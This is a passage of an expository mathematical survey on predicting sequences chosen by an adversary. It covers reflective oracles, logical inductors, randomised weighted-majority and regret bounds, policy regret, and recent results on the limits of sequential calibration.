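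The oracle's chance of answering yes depends on the question. If the same program asks about a probability of 0.7 instead, the oracle must answer yes 30% of the time, so that the program outputs 1 the other 70% of the time.

To prove that such an oracle exists, Fallenstein and colleagues consider all assignments of probabilities to the oracle's answers and the programs' outputs. The rules for the oracle and the programs determine which assignments can follow from a given one. A fixed-point theorem guarantees that at least one assignment can follow from itself. In such an assignment, the oracle's answers and the programs' outputs agree.

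Suppose the predictor asks the oracle whether the adversary will output 1 with probability above one half, and guesses 1 if the answer is yes. The adversary asks the same question about the predictor and outputs the opposite. If the adversary were more likely to output 1, the predictor would always guess 1, so the adversary would always output 0, which is a contradiction. Assuming that the adversary is more likely to output 0 leads to a contradiction in the same way. So both must choose 0 and 1 with probability one half.

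This is the Nash equilibrium of matching pennies. Fallenstein and colleagues show that agents who use a reflective oracle to choose their best action always reach a Nash equilibrium, and that for each equilibrium of a game there is a reflective oracle that produces it.

The predictor can now describe its situation consistently, but it is still right only half the time. Even this depends on the oracle making a fresh random choice each time it answers, so that an adversary who asks what the predictor will do learns only a probability. If the adversary could see the answer that the oracle gave the predictor, it could compute the guess and reverse it.

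No ordinary program can replace the oracle and always give exact answers. If one could, another program could query it for its own probability of outputting 1 and then do the opposite, and the replacement could not avoid the contradiction by answering at random. But approximation is possible. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) uses reflective oracles to build limit-computable strategies, which a program can approximate ever more closely, though it cannot determine how close it is at any point. Some of these strategies approach an approximate Nash equilibrium even when the players do not know which game they are playing.

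### Pricing a sentence about its own price

A logical inductor is an ordinary program that can also deal with questions about itself. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues designed it in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) to give probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or disproved them. For example, someone who has no quick way to compute a distant digit of π should give a probability of about 10% that it is a 7.

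The program treats each probability as a price. A share in a sentence pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a probability of 30% means the program will buy or sell a share for 30 cents. It updates its prices every day. The program is a logical inductor if no reasonably fast trading program can make unlimited profits from these prices while risking only a limited loss.

This requirement also determines how a logical inductor treats a sentence about its own price. Suppose there is a new sentence every day that reads "the price of this sentence today is below 80 cents". If the price is 70 cents, the sentence is true, and a trader who buys a share gains 30 cents. If the price is 90 cents, the sentence is false, and a trader who sells a share gains 90 cents.

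A trader could make unlimited profits if the price were clearly below 80 cents on infinitely many days, by buying on those days, or clearly above it on infinitely many days, by selling. The price must therefore approach 80 cents. *Logical Induction* (2016) proves this for any fixed threshold between $0 and $1.

Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to a person whose friend has an extremely precise brain scanner. The friend asks how likely it is that, at ten tomorrow morning, the person will give this very claim a probability below 80%. The claim is false if the person is confident at that time that it is true, and true if they are confident that it is false. Their probability should therefore settle so close to 80% that they cannot tell which side of it the scan will show.

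Each sentence is still either true or false. A trader who bought at any price below 80 cents and sold at 80 cents or more would profit every day, however close the price came to 80 cents. The definition of a logical inductor rules out this trader by requiring a trader's orders to change continuously with the price. A trader who switches from buying to selling around 80 cents therefore has to buy less and less as the price rises towards that threshold, and so trades very little close to it.

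An adversary in the prediction game faces no such restriction. It can run the logical inductor, output 1 whenever the price of "the next symbol is 1" is below 50 cents, and output 0 otherwise. The resulting sequence is the inductor's contrary sequence. The inductor never gives the correct symbol a probability above 1/2, but by the theorem the price approaches 50 cents, so the inductor's log loss approaches 1 bit per round.

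The same sentences limit how far a logical inductor can trust its own future prices. Normally, learning that tomorrow's price for a sentence will be above 80 cents is a reason to give the sentence a probability of at least 80% today. But if the sentence says that its own price tomorrow will be below 80 cents, learning this shows that the sentence is false. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore prove only that the inductor trusts its future prices when its information about them is slightly imprecise.

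All these guarantees describe long-run behaviour. Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that their logical inductor uses computing resources inefficiently and that their bounds on how quickly it converges are poor. Before its prices settle near 50 cents, the inductor may lose far more than 1 bit per round for a very long time.

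## Randomising the guess

A predictor with private randomness can toss a fair coin in every round and guess 1 for heads and 0 for tails. Whatever symbol the adversary chooses, the guess is wrong with probability one half, so the predictor makes 500 errors on average in 1,000 rounds. This holds even if the adversary knows the predictor's program and the whole history and has a halting oracle, because none of these reveals the next toss.

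No predictor can guarantee an average error rate below one half. Suppose the predictor tosses a coin that lands heads 60% of the time, and guesses 1 on heads and 0 on tails. An adversary who knows the bias but cannot see the tosses can output 0 in every round, and the predictor will be wrong 60% of the time on average. The predictor could vary the bias, but an adversary who knows the rule can work out each round's bias from the history and output the symbol that the predictor is less likely to guess, so the chance of an error is at least one half in every round.

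Averaged over all sequences, every deterministic predictor is wrong on half the rounds. Rakhlin and Sridharan (2016), in *A Tutorial on Online Supervised Learning with Applications to Node Classification*, note that randomising does not change this average, so any predictor must make mistakes on half the rounds or more for at least one sequence.

If the predictor guesses by tossing a fair coin, its errors behave like independent coin tosses, even if the adversary reacts to everything it has seen. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how likely such totals are to fall far from their average, the chance that the number of errors in n rounds differs from n/2 by t or more is at most 2·exp(−2t²/n). For 1,000 rounds and a difference of 50, this limit is just under 1.4%, and the exact chance is about 0.2%. For a million rounds, the same limit applies to a difference of about 1,580 errors,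 or 0.16% of the rounds.

A predictor that tosses a coin for every guess gets this safety but never learns anything. If the adversary keeps outputting 0101..., the coin is still wrong half the time, while a predictor that had learned the pattern would be right in every round. Pavlovic, Seidel and Yahia point out in *Testing Randomness by Matching Pennies* that it is easy to avoid losing this game but hard to take every opportunity to win. An opponent who is sure that the predictor will keep tossing a coin has no reason to randomise either, since every sequence does equally well against a coin.

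### Learning with weighted strategies

A predictor can also use randomness to learn. The better of the two strategies "always 0" and "always 1" makes at most n/2 errors in n rounds. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi (2006) point out in *Prediction, Learning, and Games* that a deterministic predictor therefore has a regret of at least n/2 on its contrary sequence. Over 1,000 rounds, that is a regret of at least 500.

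A randomised weighted-majority rule reduces this to about 19. Each strategy starts with a weight of 1. In each round, the rule picks one strategy at random, with probability proportional to its weight, and copies that strategy's guess. After seeing the symbol, it multiplies the weight of every strategy that was wrong by e^(−η), where η is a small positive number that sets the learning rate. For two strategies and 1,000 rounds, a good choice is η = 0.0745, which reduces a strategy's weight by about 7% after each error.

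Suppose the first ten symbols include seven 1s. "Always 1" has made three errors and "always 0" seven, and the rule guesses 1 with a probability of about 57%. If the first hundred symbols include seventy 1s, the probability rises to about 95%. The rule favours the better strategy more strongly as the gap in errors grows, but it behaves almost like a fair coin while the two strategies are nearly level.

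The majority rule from earlier uses no randomness and follows whichever of these two strategies has made fewer errors. The table compares the expected errors of the methods over 1,000 rounds.

| Sequence | Better strategy | Majority rule | Fair coin | Weighted rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1111... | 0 | 1 | 500 | about 10 |
| 1010... | 500 | 1,000 | 500 | about 509 |
| 300 1s and 700 0s, in the worst order | 300 | 600 | 500 | at most 319 |

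An adversary who knows the weights but not the random picks can always output the symbol the weighted rule is less likely to guess. This produces 1010... or 0101..., and the predictor makes only about nine more errors than the better strategy.

Nick Littlestone and Manfred Warmuth named the algorithm. In the deterministic version in their paper *The Weighted Majority Algorithm* (1992), the predictor guesses the symbol with more total weight behind it. This works well when one strategy makes very few errors, but they prove only that its long-run error rate is at most about twice that of the best strategy. Their randomised version can bring the expected error rate as close as desired to the best strategy's. The difference comes from rounds in which the strategies are almost evenly split, because the adversary can make a deterministic predictor wrong in all of them but a randomised one in only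 about half.

*Optimal Prediction Using Expert Advice* (2023) gives a sharper comparison. Apart from negligible terms, the bound on expected errors for the optimal randomised rule is half the nearly optimal bound on errors for deterministic rules.

### Why the regret stays small

The proof tracks the total weight of all N strategies, which starts at N. Let p be the share of the weight held by strategies that are wrong in a given round. The rule picks strategies in proportion to their weights, so p is also the rule's chance of error. The round multiplies the total weight by 1 − p + p·e^(−η), and by a standard inequality this factor is at most exp(−ηp + η²/8). The total weight therefore shrinks whenever the predictor is likely to err.

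Let L be the predictor's expected number of errors over n rounds, which is the sum of the values of p. The final total weight is at most N·exp(−ηL + nη²/8). It is also at least the weight of the best strategy, which is exp(−ηB) if that strategy has made B errors. Comparing these two quantities and taking logarithms gives

L − B ≤ (ln N)/η + nη/8.

The first term is large when η is small, because the rule is slow to abandon bad strategies, and the second is large when η is large, because the rule commits too quickly and the adversary can exploit this. The best choice is η = √(8 ln N / n), which makes the two terms equal and limits the expected regret to √((n ln N)/2). With N = 2 and n = 1,000, that limit is 18.6.

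The limit grows much more slowly than the number of rounds. For two strategies and a million rounds, the formula gives the figure of 589 mentioned earlier, which is only 0.06% of the rounds. The limit also grows slowly with the number of strategies, and is only about 59 for 1,024 strategies and 1,000 rounds. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi show that no rule can improve on this formula in general when the numbers of strategies and rounds are both large. If the number of rounds is unknown, the predictor can reduce η as play goes on, and its regret per round still tends to zero.

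Bad luck can push the actual number of errors above the expected number. With two strategies and 1,000 rounds, there is at least a 99% chance that the actual regret is at most about 67. Most of that 67 is an allowance for luck in the predictor's own picks.

The strategies can be more complex than "always 0". For example, they can include every way of switching between "always 0" and "always 1" at most four times in 1,000 rounds. There are about 83 billion of these, but the regret limit is only about 112 because it depends on the logarithm of the number of strategies. On a sequence that alternates between blocks of 200 zeros and 200 ones, both fixed strategies make at least 400 errors, while the weighted rule makes at most 112 expected errors. Updating 83 billion weights one by one would be impractical, but efficient methods exist for this case.

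### Hannan, Blackwell and Cover

Low-regret prediction is older than the weighted-majority rule. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi trace it to the 1950s, when the statisticians James Hannan and David Blackwell were studying repeated games. Blackwell's 1956 theorem applies to games whose payoffs consist of several numbers, and gives conditions under which a player can force the long-run averages of all these numbers towards a chosen target. A predictor can treat its regret against each strategy as one of the numbers and aim to bring all the averages to zero or below.

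Hannan's method, published in 1957, randomises the guess without weights. In each round, the predictor adds a random number to each strategy's error count and follows the strategy with the lowest total. The noise makes no difference when one strategy is far ahead, but when two are close it makes the choice hard to predict, unlike the majority rule's choice on 1010...

If the random numbers are uniform between 0 and √(nN), the expected regret is at most 2√(nN). This is about 89 for two strategies and 1,000 rounds, compared with 19 for the weighted rule. For 1,024 strategies the limit exceeds 2,000 errors, so it is uninformative for a game of 1,000 rounds. Noise with an exponential distribution, which produces occasional large values, restores the slow logarithmic growth.

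In 1965 the information theorist Thomas Cover worked out exactly which expected error counts a randomised predictor can achieve. Suppose each sequence of length n is given an error budget, which is the expected number of errors allowed on it, and the budgets of any two sequences that differ in one symbol differ by at most 1. Rakhlin and Sridharan present Cover's result that a predictor meeting every budget exactly exists if and only if the budgets average n/2 over all sequences.

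For example, suppose there are three rounds and the predictor wants to do well when one symbol dominates. The better of "always 0" and "always 1" makes no errors on 000 and 111 and one error on each of the other six sequences, an average of 0.75. The error budgets must average 1.5, so the predictor adds 0.75 to each, allowing 0.75 errors on 000 and 111 and 1.75 on the others.

The predictor meets these budgets by tossing a fair coin in the first round and, in the second, guessing with probability 3/4 that the first symbol will repeat. In the third round, it guesses the same symbol again if the first two match and tosses a fair coin if they differ. Its expected number of errors is 1/2 + 1/4 + 0 = 0.75 on 000 and 1/2 + 1/4 + 1 = 1.75 on 001.

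In general, the predictor treats all later symbols as coin tosses and compares the average error budget after a 0 with the average after a 1. If the two averages are equal, it guesses by tossing a fair coin, and if they differ by one error, it guesses the symbol with the smaller average with certainty. Instead of computing the averages, it can draw a single random continuation in each round, which gives the same expected number of errors.

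Over 1,000 rounds, no predictor can guarantee fewer than about 12.6 errors more than the better of "always 0" and "always 1". The weighted rule's limit of 18.6 is therefore close to the best possible.

### Announcing a probability instead of tossing a coin

A predictor needs to randomise only when it must guess exactly 0 or 1. If it can predict a number between 0 and 1, it can hedge without randomness, but whether this works as well as randomising depends on how the game scores the prediction.

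One common score is squared loss, the square of the difference between the announced number and the symbol. A predictor that announces 0.5 has a loss of 0.25 whichever symbol occurs, so the adversary cannot increase the loss even if it knows the announcement in advance. If the predictor announces 0 or 1, its loss is 1 whenever the adversary chooses the other symbol.

Under squared loss, randomising is worse than announcing the average. In the table, one predictor guesses 1 with a probability of 70% and 0 otherwise, while the other announces 0.7.

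| Symbol | Expected squared loss of the random guess | Squared loss of announcing 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.09 |
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.49 |

The difference is 0.21 in both rows, which is the variance of the random guess. Under squared loss, the expected loss of a random prediction is the loss of its average plus its variance, and variance is never negative. *A Unified Approach to Universal Prediction* (2013) uses this to show that a deterministic predictor can match any randomised one.

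Squared loss also allows much lower regret. Bounds in Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi imply that a deterministic predictor can keep its regret against "always 0" and "always 1" below 2 ln 2 (about 1.4) for any number of rounds by announcing a weighted average of the strategies' guesses.

*How to Use Expert Advice*, by Cesa-Bianchi, Freund and colleagues, uses a score closer to the original game, the absolute difference between the announced number and the symbol. If the predictor guesses 1 with probability equal to the announced number, this difference is its chance of error, which is the Leshem score. A deterministic rule for announcing numbers therefore becomes a randomised rule for guessing, with the same expected loss.

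A predictor that must guess yes or no cannot hedge this way. The walker from the earlier example cannot take 70% of an umbrella, but can use a biased coin toss to take the whole umbrella with 70% probability. On average, this gives the same result as a partial umbrella would, provided that whoever controls the rain does not see the toss.

### When the adversary learns the toss

The fair-coin guarantee weakens as the adversary gets better at predicting the coin. If the adversary can predict each toss with probability 0.6, it can force errors in 60% of the rounds, and if it always knows the toss, it can make every guess wrong. An adversary that sees which strategy the weighted rule has picked can also make every guess wrong, so the regret is again at least n/2.

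Leaks are easy to overlook when the coin is a pseudorandom generator, which computes its bits from a short secret called the seed. Anyone with the seed and the program can compute the same bits. Suppose the seed leaks after 300 of 1,000 rounds. The predictor will make an expected 150 errors before the leak and 700 after it, or 850 in total. Its error rate is normal for the first 300 rounds, so good past results are no evidence that the seed is safe.

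A weak generator can fail without any leak. Pavlovic and colleagues describe a player who randomises the symbols in the even places and alternates 0s and 1s in the odd ones. Both symbols are equally common, but an adversary who notices the pattern can predict half of the tosses with certainty and has an even chance of guessing each of the others. If a predictor used these bits to randomise its guesses, such an adversary could make it wrong 75% of the time.

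A very short program can print a sequence that passes simple statistical tests for randomness. For example, writing the numbers 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on in binary, one after another, gives the string 011011100101110111... In the long run, every block of a given length occurs equally often in this string, as in fair coin tosses.

An adversary could look for such programs systematically. Pavlovic and colleagues propose testing whether some rule can reproduce the opponent's past moves from a description at least m bits shorter than the moves themselves. For any rule fixed in advance, fewer than one in 2ᵐ⁻¹ strings of a given length pass this test. If m is 7, fair coin tosses have less than a 1/64 chance of passing, so a success is a good reason to use the rule to predict the next move. But testing many rules makes chance successes more common, and an adversary with limited time may never reach the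 right rule.

The time of the toss matters only because it affects what the adversary can learn. A predictor can toss 1,000 coins in the morning and write down the results, and the guarantee still holds if the list stays hidden. Tossing each coin only when it is needed is safer because there is no list to steal. If the predictor must reveal its toss before the adversary chooses a symbol, randomising does not help.

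If a predictor reuses a toss, an adversary can also learn it from the first guess, like the secret bit in the earlier example. Even against an oblivious adversary, reuse makes the number of errors much more variable. A predictor that tosses one coin before the game and makes the same guess in all 1,000 rounds still averages 500 errors on any sequence, but on 111... it makes either none or 1,000.

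### Adversaries that react to past guesses

Seeing past guesses does not help an adversary against the weighted rule, as long as the rule makes each random choice independently. The rule's probabilities depend only on past symbols, not on which strategies it picked. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi prove that any rule with this property keeps the same limit on regret even when the adversary can adapt, if regret is measured by the rule's probability of error in each round.

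But low regret means less against an adversary who reacts. Regret compares the predictor with other strategies on the same symbols, even though the adversary might have chosen different symbols if the predictor had guessed differently. This matters for a trader whose purchases move the price, but a weather forecaster can usually ignore it because forecasts don't affect the rain.

Suppose an adversary outputs only 1s after the first round if the predictor's first guess is 1, but tosses a fair coin in every later round if that guess is 0. A predictor that makes its first guess by tossing a fair coin and then uses the weighted rule has low regret in both cases. Yet it makes about 255 errors on average in 1,000 rounds, because half the time its first guess is 0 and it then faces coin tosses, while a predictor that always guessed 1 would make at most one error.

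Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012) define policy regret in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* to capture this loss. Policy regret is the player's expected loss minus the loss the best comparison strategy would have had if it had played from the start and the adversary had reacted to its choices instead. Against an oblivious adversary, it equals ordinary regret.

When the adversary can assign any loss between 0 and 1 to each action, no player can guarantee low policy regret against every adaptive adversary. One such adversary picks an action that the player is likely to choose first. If the player chooses it, every action has a loss of 1 in every later round. Otherwise, every action has a loss of 0. If the player chooses that action with probability p, the policy regret grows in proportion to p times the number of rounds. The ordinary regret is zero, because all actions have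 the same loss in each round.

A player could even lower its ordinary regret by playing badly. If it finds an action that makes the adversary punish every choice in the next round, it can keep repeating that action. Its losses then grow as fast as those of the alternatives it is compared with, so its regret stays low although it has learned nothing useful. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) likewise holds that ordinary regret has no natural interpretation against an adaptive adversary.

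EXP3 is a randomised weighting algorithm for players who see only the loss of the action they chose. Arora and colleagues describe an adversary that copies EXP3's calculations and sets each action's loss equal to the probability that EXP3 gives it. EXP3 drifts towards choosing all actions equally often and keeps incurring losses. If the player had stuck to one action, the adversary's copy would have given that action lower and lower probabilities, and the losses would have shrunk.

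A player can achieve low policy regret if the adversary's reactions depend only on the player's last m actions. Arora and colleagues divide the game into batches and have the player repeat one action throughout each batch, updating its weights only at the end. After the first m rounds of a batch, the adversary reacts as if the player had always chosen that action, so the player learns the loss it would incur by sticking to it.

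Long batches give cleaner information but fewer chances to learn. For two actions and an adversary that remembers one past action, the bounds suggest batches of about 75 rounds. Policy regret over a million rounds is then at most about 40,000, or 4% of the rounds. This is far more than the weighted rule's ordinary regret of 589, but its share of the rounds still shrinks as the game gets longer.

Guessing by flipping a fair coin still keeps expected errors to half the rounds, however the adversary reacts. But a predictor that guesses this way may miss the chance to steer the adversary into producing sequences that are much easier to predict.

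### One confident prediction

A predictor that must guess every round, against an adversary that may output anything, can guarantee being right in at most half the rounds. It can predict with far more confidence if it needs to be right only once, may choose when to guess, and knows that 1s are rare. Drucker's *High-Confidence Predictions under Adversarial Uncertainty* gives the example of finding a safe time for an action that takes one round, where 0 means safe and 1 means dangerous.

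Even if at most one 1 will ever occur, a deterministic predictor cannot guarantee success. As long as it sees only 0s, it either makes its prediction in some fixed round, where the adversary can put the 1, or never makes one. A randomised predictor can choose one of the first 100 rounds at random and predict a 0 there. Wherever the adversary puts the 1, the prediction fails with probability at most 1%. If up to ten 1s may occur, choosing from the first 1,000 rounds gives the same bound.

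Drucker proves that a much weaker assumption is enough. The share of 1s so far need only keep returning to some level ε, such as 5%, or come ever closer to it. There may be infinitely many 1s, and they may come in long runs. A randomised predictor can then predict a 0 correctly with a probability as close as desired to 1 − ε, here 95%. This is essentially as good as if each symbol independently had a 5% chance of being a 1.

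The predictor keeps a stack of chips that measures how safe the recent past has been. For a level of 5%, it adds one chip after every 0 and removes 19 after every 1, or all of them if there are fewer than 19. It also picks one round at random from a long block. When that round arrives, it predicts a 0 with a small probability proportional to the height of the stack. If it makes no prediction, it starts again with an empty stack and a longer block.

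After sixty 0s and then a 1, for example, the stack has 41 chips. Three more 1s in a row would remove them all, and the predictor would make no guesses until new 0s arrived.

The proof considers each chip separately. A chip adds the same amount to the chance of a prediction in each round it spends on the stack. It can stay there for long only if 1s make up not much more than 5% of those rounds, because more frequent 1s would soon remove it. Chips that leave quickly contribute little. The chance of a wrong prediction is therefore at most slightly above 5% on any sequence. If 1s are too common, the predictor may never make a prediction, which Drucker counts as a failure, but it is still unlikely to wrongly predict a 0.

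No method can do better under the same assumption. If the adversary makes each symbol a 1 independently, with a probability that starts above 5% and falls towards 5%, every prediction of a 0 has less than a 95% chance of being correct.

Drucker also considers forecasts of the form "a share p of the next N symbols will be 1s", where the predictor chooses p, N and when to make the forecast. Here the sequence can be anything. The predictor picks a block at random, with a length of 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. It observes the first half and forecasts the same share of 1s for the second half. The share of 1s may change sharply between halves at some block lengths, but not at most of them, because it always lies between 0 and 1.

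To be accurate to within 0.1 with a 90% chance of success, Drucker's method may need a sequence of up to 2⁴⁰⁰⁰ symbols, a number with 1,205 digits. The proof also assumes that the sequence does not react to the forecast. An adversary who hears the forecast could make it wrong by making the next N symbols all 0s or all 1s, so the predictor would have to keep the forecast private until all N symbols have appeared.

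## Keeping probability forecasts calibrated

A forecaster who must give a probability in every round can aim to be calibrated, meaning that the event happens in about 70% of the rounds where they say 70%, and likewise for every other probability they use. To check this, we group the rounds by forecast and compare the number of times the event happened in each group with the number the forecast implies. If it rains on 64 of the 100 days with a forecast of 70%, that group is off by 6. The calibration error is the sum of these differences over all groups.

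A calibrated forecaster need not be accurate. *Breaking the $T^{2/3}$ Barrier for Sequential Calibration* (Dagan, Golowich and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a year in which it rains every day in the first half and never in the second. A forecaster who says 100% in the first half and 0% in the second is perfectly calibrated, but so is one who says 50% every day.

### The threshold adversary

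In 1982 the statistician Philip Dawid studied "coherent" forecasters, whose forecasts all follow from a single prior by the rules of probability. He proved that such a forecaster must be certain in advance that its forecasts will be calibrated in the long run. If they turn out miscalibrated, the forecaster cannot correct for this without giving up coherence. Only a prior that is calibrated on every possible sequence would avoid this conflict, and Dawid doubted that one existed, though he did not rule it out.

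Oakes (1985) proved the claim in his title, *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist*. In his example, the chance of rain depends on the forecast. If the forecast is 50% or less, the chance of rain is 50 points higher than the forecast. If the forecast is above 50%, the chance of rain is 100% minus the forecast. So it rains on 80% of the days with a forecast of 30%, and on 20% of the days with a forecast of 80%. No forecast equals the chance it produces, though some come close. For example, a forecast of 51% produces a chance of 49%.

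Dawid's comment on Oakes's article uses a harsher rule, under which the event happens exactly when the announced probability is below one half. This produces the forecaster's contrary sequence, with a 0 whenever the forecast is one half. The table shows how four deterministic forecasters do against this threshold adversary over 1,000 rounds.

| Forecaster | Symbols | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
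| Always says 50% | only 0s | 500 |
| Always says 49% | only 1s | 510 |
| Always says 90% | only 0s | 900 |
| Share of 1s so far, after adding an imaginary 0 and 1 | 0101... | about 502 |

No deterministic forecaster can get below 500. Every round with a given forecast has the same outcome, so the errors within a pile all have the same sign and never cancel, and each is at least one half. Sorting the rounds more coarsely does not help either. With only two piles, one for forecasts below one half and one for the rest, the event always happens in the first and never in the second.

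In the same exchange, the statistician Mark Schervish showed that every forecasting rule fails in this way on uncountably many sequences. The statistics forum thread *Difference of calibration and forecast with examples* quotes his view that the purpose of probabilistic induction is to learn from what nature has done, rather than to eventually determine what it will do next.

### A single estimate

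The same problem can arise in a single round. In Leong's LessWrong post *The Unexpected Clanging*, a monkey with a cymbal is in one of two boxes, and you have to estimate the probability p that it is in the first. Omega, an AI that can simulate your entire deliberation, has already worked out your final estimate. Omega put the monkey in the first box with probability p/2, or with certainty if p is 0 or you form no estimate.

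An estimate of 60% makes the true probability 30%, and an estimate of 0% makes it 100%. As soon as you settle on any estimate, you know it is wrong. Leong designed the example to show that an event can depend on your expectations even if you make no decision based on them.

One commenter asks why it matters if the estimate is slightly off. An estimate of 1% is wrong by only half a point, whereas the threshold adversary makes every forecast wrong by at least 50 points. Another comment points out that you still know how the monkey's location depends on your estimate, so you have some control over where the monkey is. For example, if Omega goes by your official estimate, you can ensure that the monkey is in the first box by giving an estimate of 0%.

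Other commenters suggest using a quantum random number generator to choose the estimate, because no simulation could predict its result. In the repeated game, this kind of randomness is enough to keep a forecaster calibrated.

### Choosing between neighbouring forecasts

Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved that a randomising forecaster can be calibrated in the long run against any adversary that chooses each symbol before seeing the current forecast. *Calibrated Forecasts* (Hart, 2022) reports that several journals rejected their paper without review, saying the result could not be true. Their technical report came out in 1991, but the paper did not appear until 1998.

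In a simple version of the method, the forecaster uses only multiples of 10%, from 0% to 100%, and chooses at random between two neighbouring values. In *An Elementary Predictor Obtaining $2\sqrt{T}+1$ Distance to Calibration*, Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues (2024) credit this version to a later proof by Foster and to work by Foster and Sergiu Hart.

Suppose the forecaster tosses a fair coin to choose between forecasts of 40% and 50%. A threshold adversary who sees the result outputs a 1 after every 40% and a 0 after every 50%, so the average error is 55 points per round. An adversary who knows only the odds cannot match its symbols to the forecasts in this way. If it makes half of the symbols 1s, about half of the symbols that follow each forecast value are 1s. The 40% forecasts are then off by about 10 points and the 50% forecasts are nearly right, so the average error is about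 5 points.

If the adversary output only 1s instead, both piles would contain too many 1s and the forecaster would move to higher values. To choose the next pair, the forecaster keeps a balance for each value, which is the number of 1s in that value's pile minus the number its forecasts implied. The balance at 0% can never be negative and the balance at 100% can never be positive, so there must be two neighbouring values where the lower one's balance is positive or zero and the higher one's is negative or zero.

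For example, suppose the rounds forecast at 40% have produced two more 1s than they should have, and the rounds forecast at 50% have produced one too few. The forecaster now says 40% with probability 1/3 and 50% with probability 2/3. A 1 would increase the imbalance at 40% but reduce it at 50%, and a 0 would do the opposite. With these probabilities, the two effects nearly cancel on average, whichever symbol the adversary chooses.

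The sum of the squared balances, which is 5 at this point, measures the total imbalance. If the adversary outputs a 1, the sum rises by 0.42 on average; if it outputs a 0, the sum rises by 0.35 on average. An adversary that saw the forecast before choosing could make the sum rise by 1.75 on average. Part of the remaining increase comes from the gap between neighbouring forecast values, and a finer grid reduces that part.

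### Hart's minimax proof

Hart gives a short proof that a calibrated strategy exists, without constructing one. The adversary, whom he calls the rainmaker, may randomise and react to all past weather and forecasts, but chooses today's weather without seeing today's forecast.

Suppose first that the forecaster knows the rainmaker's strategy and can work out the chance of rain each day from the history. The forecaster rounds this chance to the nearest of ten values, 5%, 15% and so on up to 95%, and announces the result. Rounding adds at most 5 percentage points of error. The rest comes from luck, because the number of rainy days among those given the same forecast will differ somewhat from its expected value.

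With 1,000 days and about 100 in each pile, the average difference is at most 5 days per pile, or 50 days over all ten piles. This adds another 5 percentage points, so the expected calibration error is at most 10% of the number of days.

The forecaster does not know the rainmaker's strategy, but John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 covers this case. In a finite game where both players may randomise, if every opponent's strategy has a reply that achieves a certain average score, then some single strategy achieves that score against every opponent. The forecaster therefore has one strategy that keeps the expected error at 10% or less against every rainmaker.

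Swapping "for every" and "there is" in this way is usually invalid. As Hart notes, every child has a mother, but no one is the mother of all children. Both of the theorem's conditions are necessary. It fails for matching pennies if the players can't randomise, and for a contest to name the higher number, because each player has infinitely many choices.

More generally, Hart shows that N³ days are enough for an expected error of 1/N. An error of 1% therefore takes at most a million days, or about 2,700 years.

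### How small the calibration error can be

A finer grid of forecast values reduces the rounding error but leaves fewer rounds at each value, which increases the effect of luck. *Efficient Sequential Calibration with $O(T^{2/3-\epsilon})$ Error Bound* (Zhang, 2026) describes this trade-off. With m values and T rounds, rounding contributes an error of about T/m, and the difficulty of controlling the error at every value contributes about √(mT).

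For a million rounds, ignoring constant factors, the two errors are about 100,000 and 3,200 with ten values, and about 1,000 and 32,000 with a thousand values. With a hundred values, each error is about 10,000, which is close to the best total. In general, the best number of values m for T rounds is about T^(1/3), which gives an error of about T^(2/3). For over two decades, nobody found a method with a smaller exponent. The best lower bound was √T, an error that an adversary can force by tossing a fair coin for each symbol.

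Progress on both bounds came from a game that Mingda Qiao and Gregory Valiant introduced in 2021. Two players, the pointer and the labeler, start with a row of empty cells. In each round, the pointer chooses an empty cell. The labeler may erase minus signs to the left of that cell and plus signs to the right, and must then put a plus or a minus in the chosen cell. The pointer tries to maximize the number of signs left at the end, and the labeler tries to minimize it.

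Each cell represents a range of possible chances of the event, and a sign in it represents an error that has built up at a nearby forecast value. A plus means the event has happened too often after that forecast. Suppose it has rained too often after forecasts of 70%, and the true chance of rain today is 40%. The forecaster can reduce the excess by saying 70%, because today will probably be dry. This is why the labeler may erase plus signs to the right of the chosen cell.

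Qiao and Zheng (2024) note in *On the Distance from Calibration in Sequential Prediction* that perfect calibration sometimes requires a forecaster who knows the true chances to "lie" by announcing a probability they know to be wrong.

Qiao and Valiant used good strategies for the pointer to show that an adversary can force a calibration error of about T^0.528. Dagan and colleagues showed that good strategies for the labeler in a variant of the game also give good forecasters. In this variant, the pointer can choose a cell again after the labeler has erased its sign.

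Their labeler divides the row into two halves and uses the same method on each. If the pointer moves to the right half after spending many rounds in the left, the labeler can erase every minus on the left. It can then place more minuses on the right, which reduces the number of pluses there. They used this strategy to prove that the best possible exponent is below 2/3, though they did not calculate by how much. They also raised the lower bound to T^0.54389, using an oblivious adversary.

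Their upper bound relies on the minimax theorem, so it does not provide an efficient forecasting method. Zhang found one whose computing time grows roughly as T^3.5. For 1,000 rounds that is about 3 × 10¹⁰ steps, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors.

In October 2026, Dai and Fishelson gave the first explicit exponent below 2/3, 0.662942288, in *Explicit Asymptotic Bounds for Sequential Calibration Beyond $T^{2/3}$*. They simplified the labeler's strategy and found a better way to turn it into a forecaster. With Dagan and colleagues' conversion, the same strategy would give an exponent of about 0.6648.

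The table shows what these bounds give for a million rounds. The proofs leave out constant factors, so the numbers are useful only for comparing rates of growth.

| Result | Type of bound | Growth | A million rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foster and Vohra | upper | T^(2/3) | 10,000 |
| Dai and Fishelson | upper | T^0.6629 | about 9,500 |
| Dagan and colleagues | lower | T^0.5439 | about 1,830 |
| Qiao and Valiant | lower | T^0.528 | about 1,470 |
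| Fair coin tosses | lower | T^0.5 | 1,000 |

The improvement in the upper bound is small, and there is still a large gap between it and the best lower bound.

### Distance to calibration

A tiny change in the forecasts can greatly change the calibration error. Suppose half of the symbols are 1s and the forecaster always says 50%, so the error is zero. If the forecaster instead says 50.1%, 50.01%, 50.001% and so on, no forecast repeats. Calibration is measured separately for each distinct forecast, so each round is now judged alone, and the error rises to about half the number of rounds.

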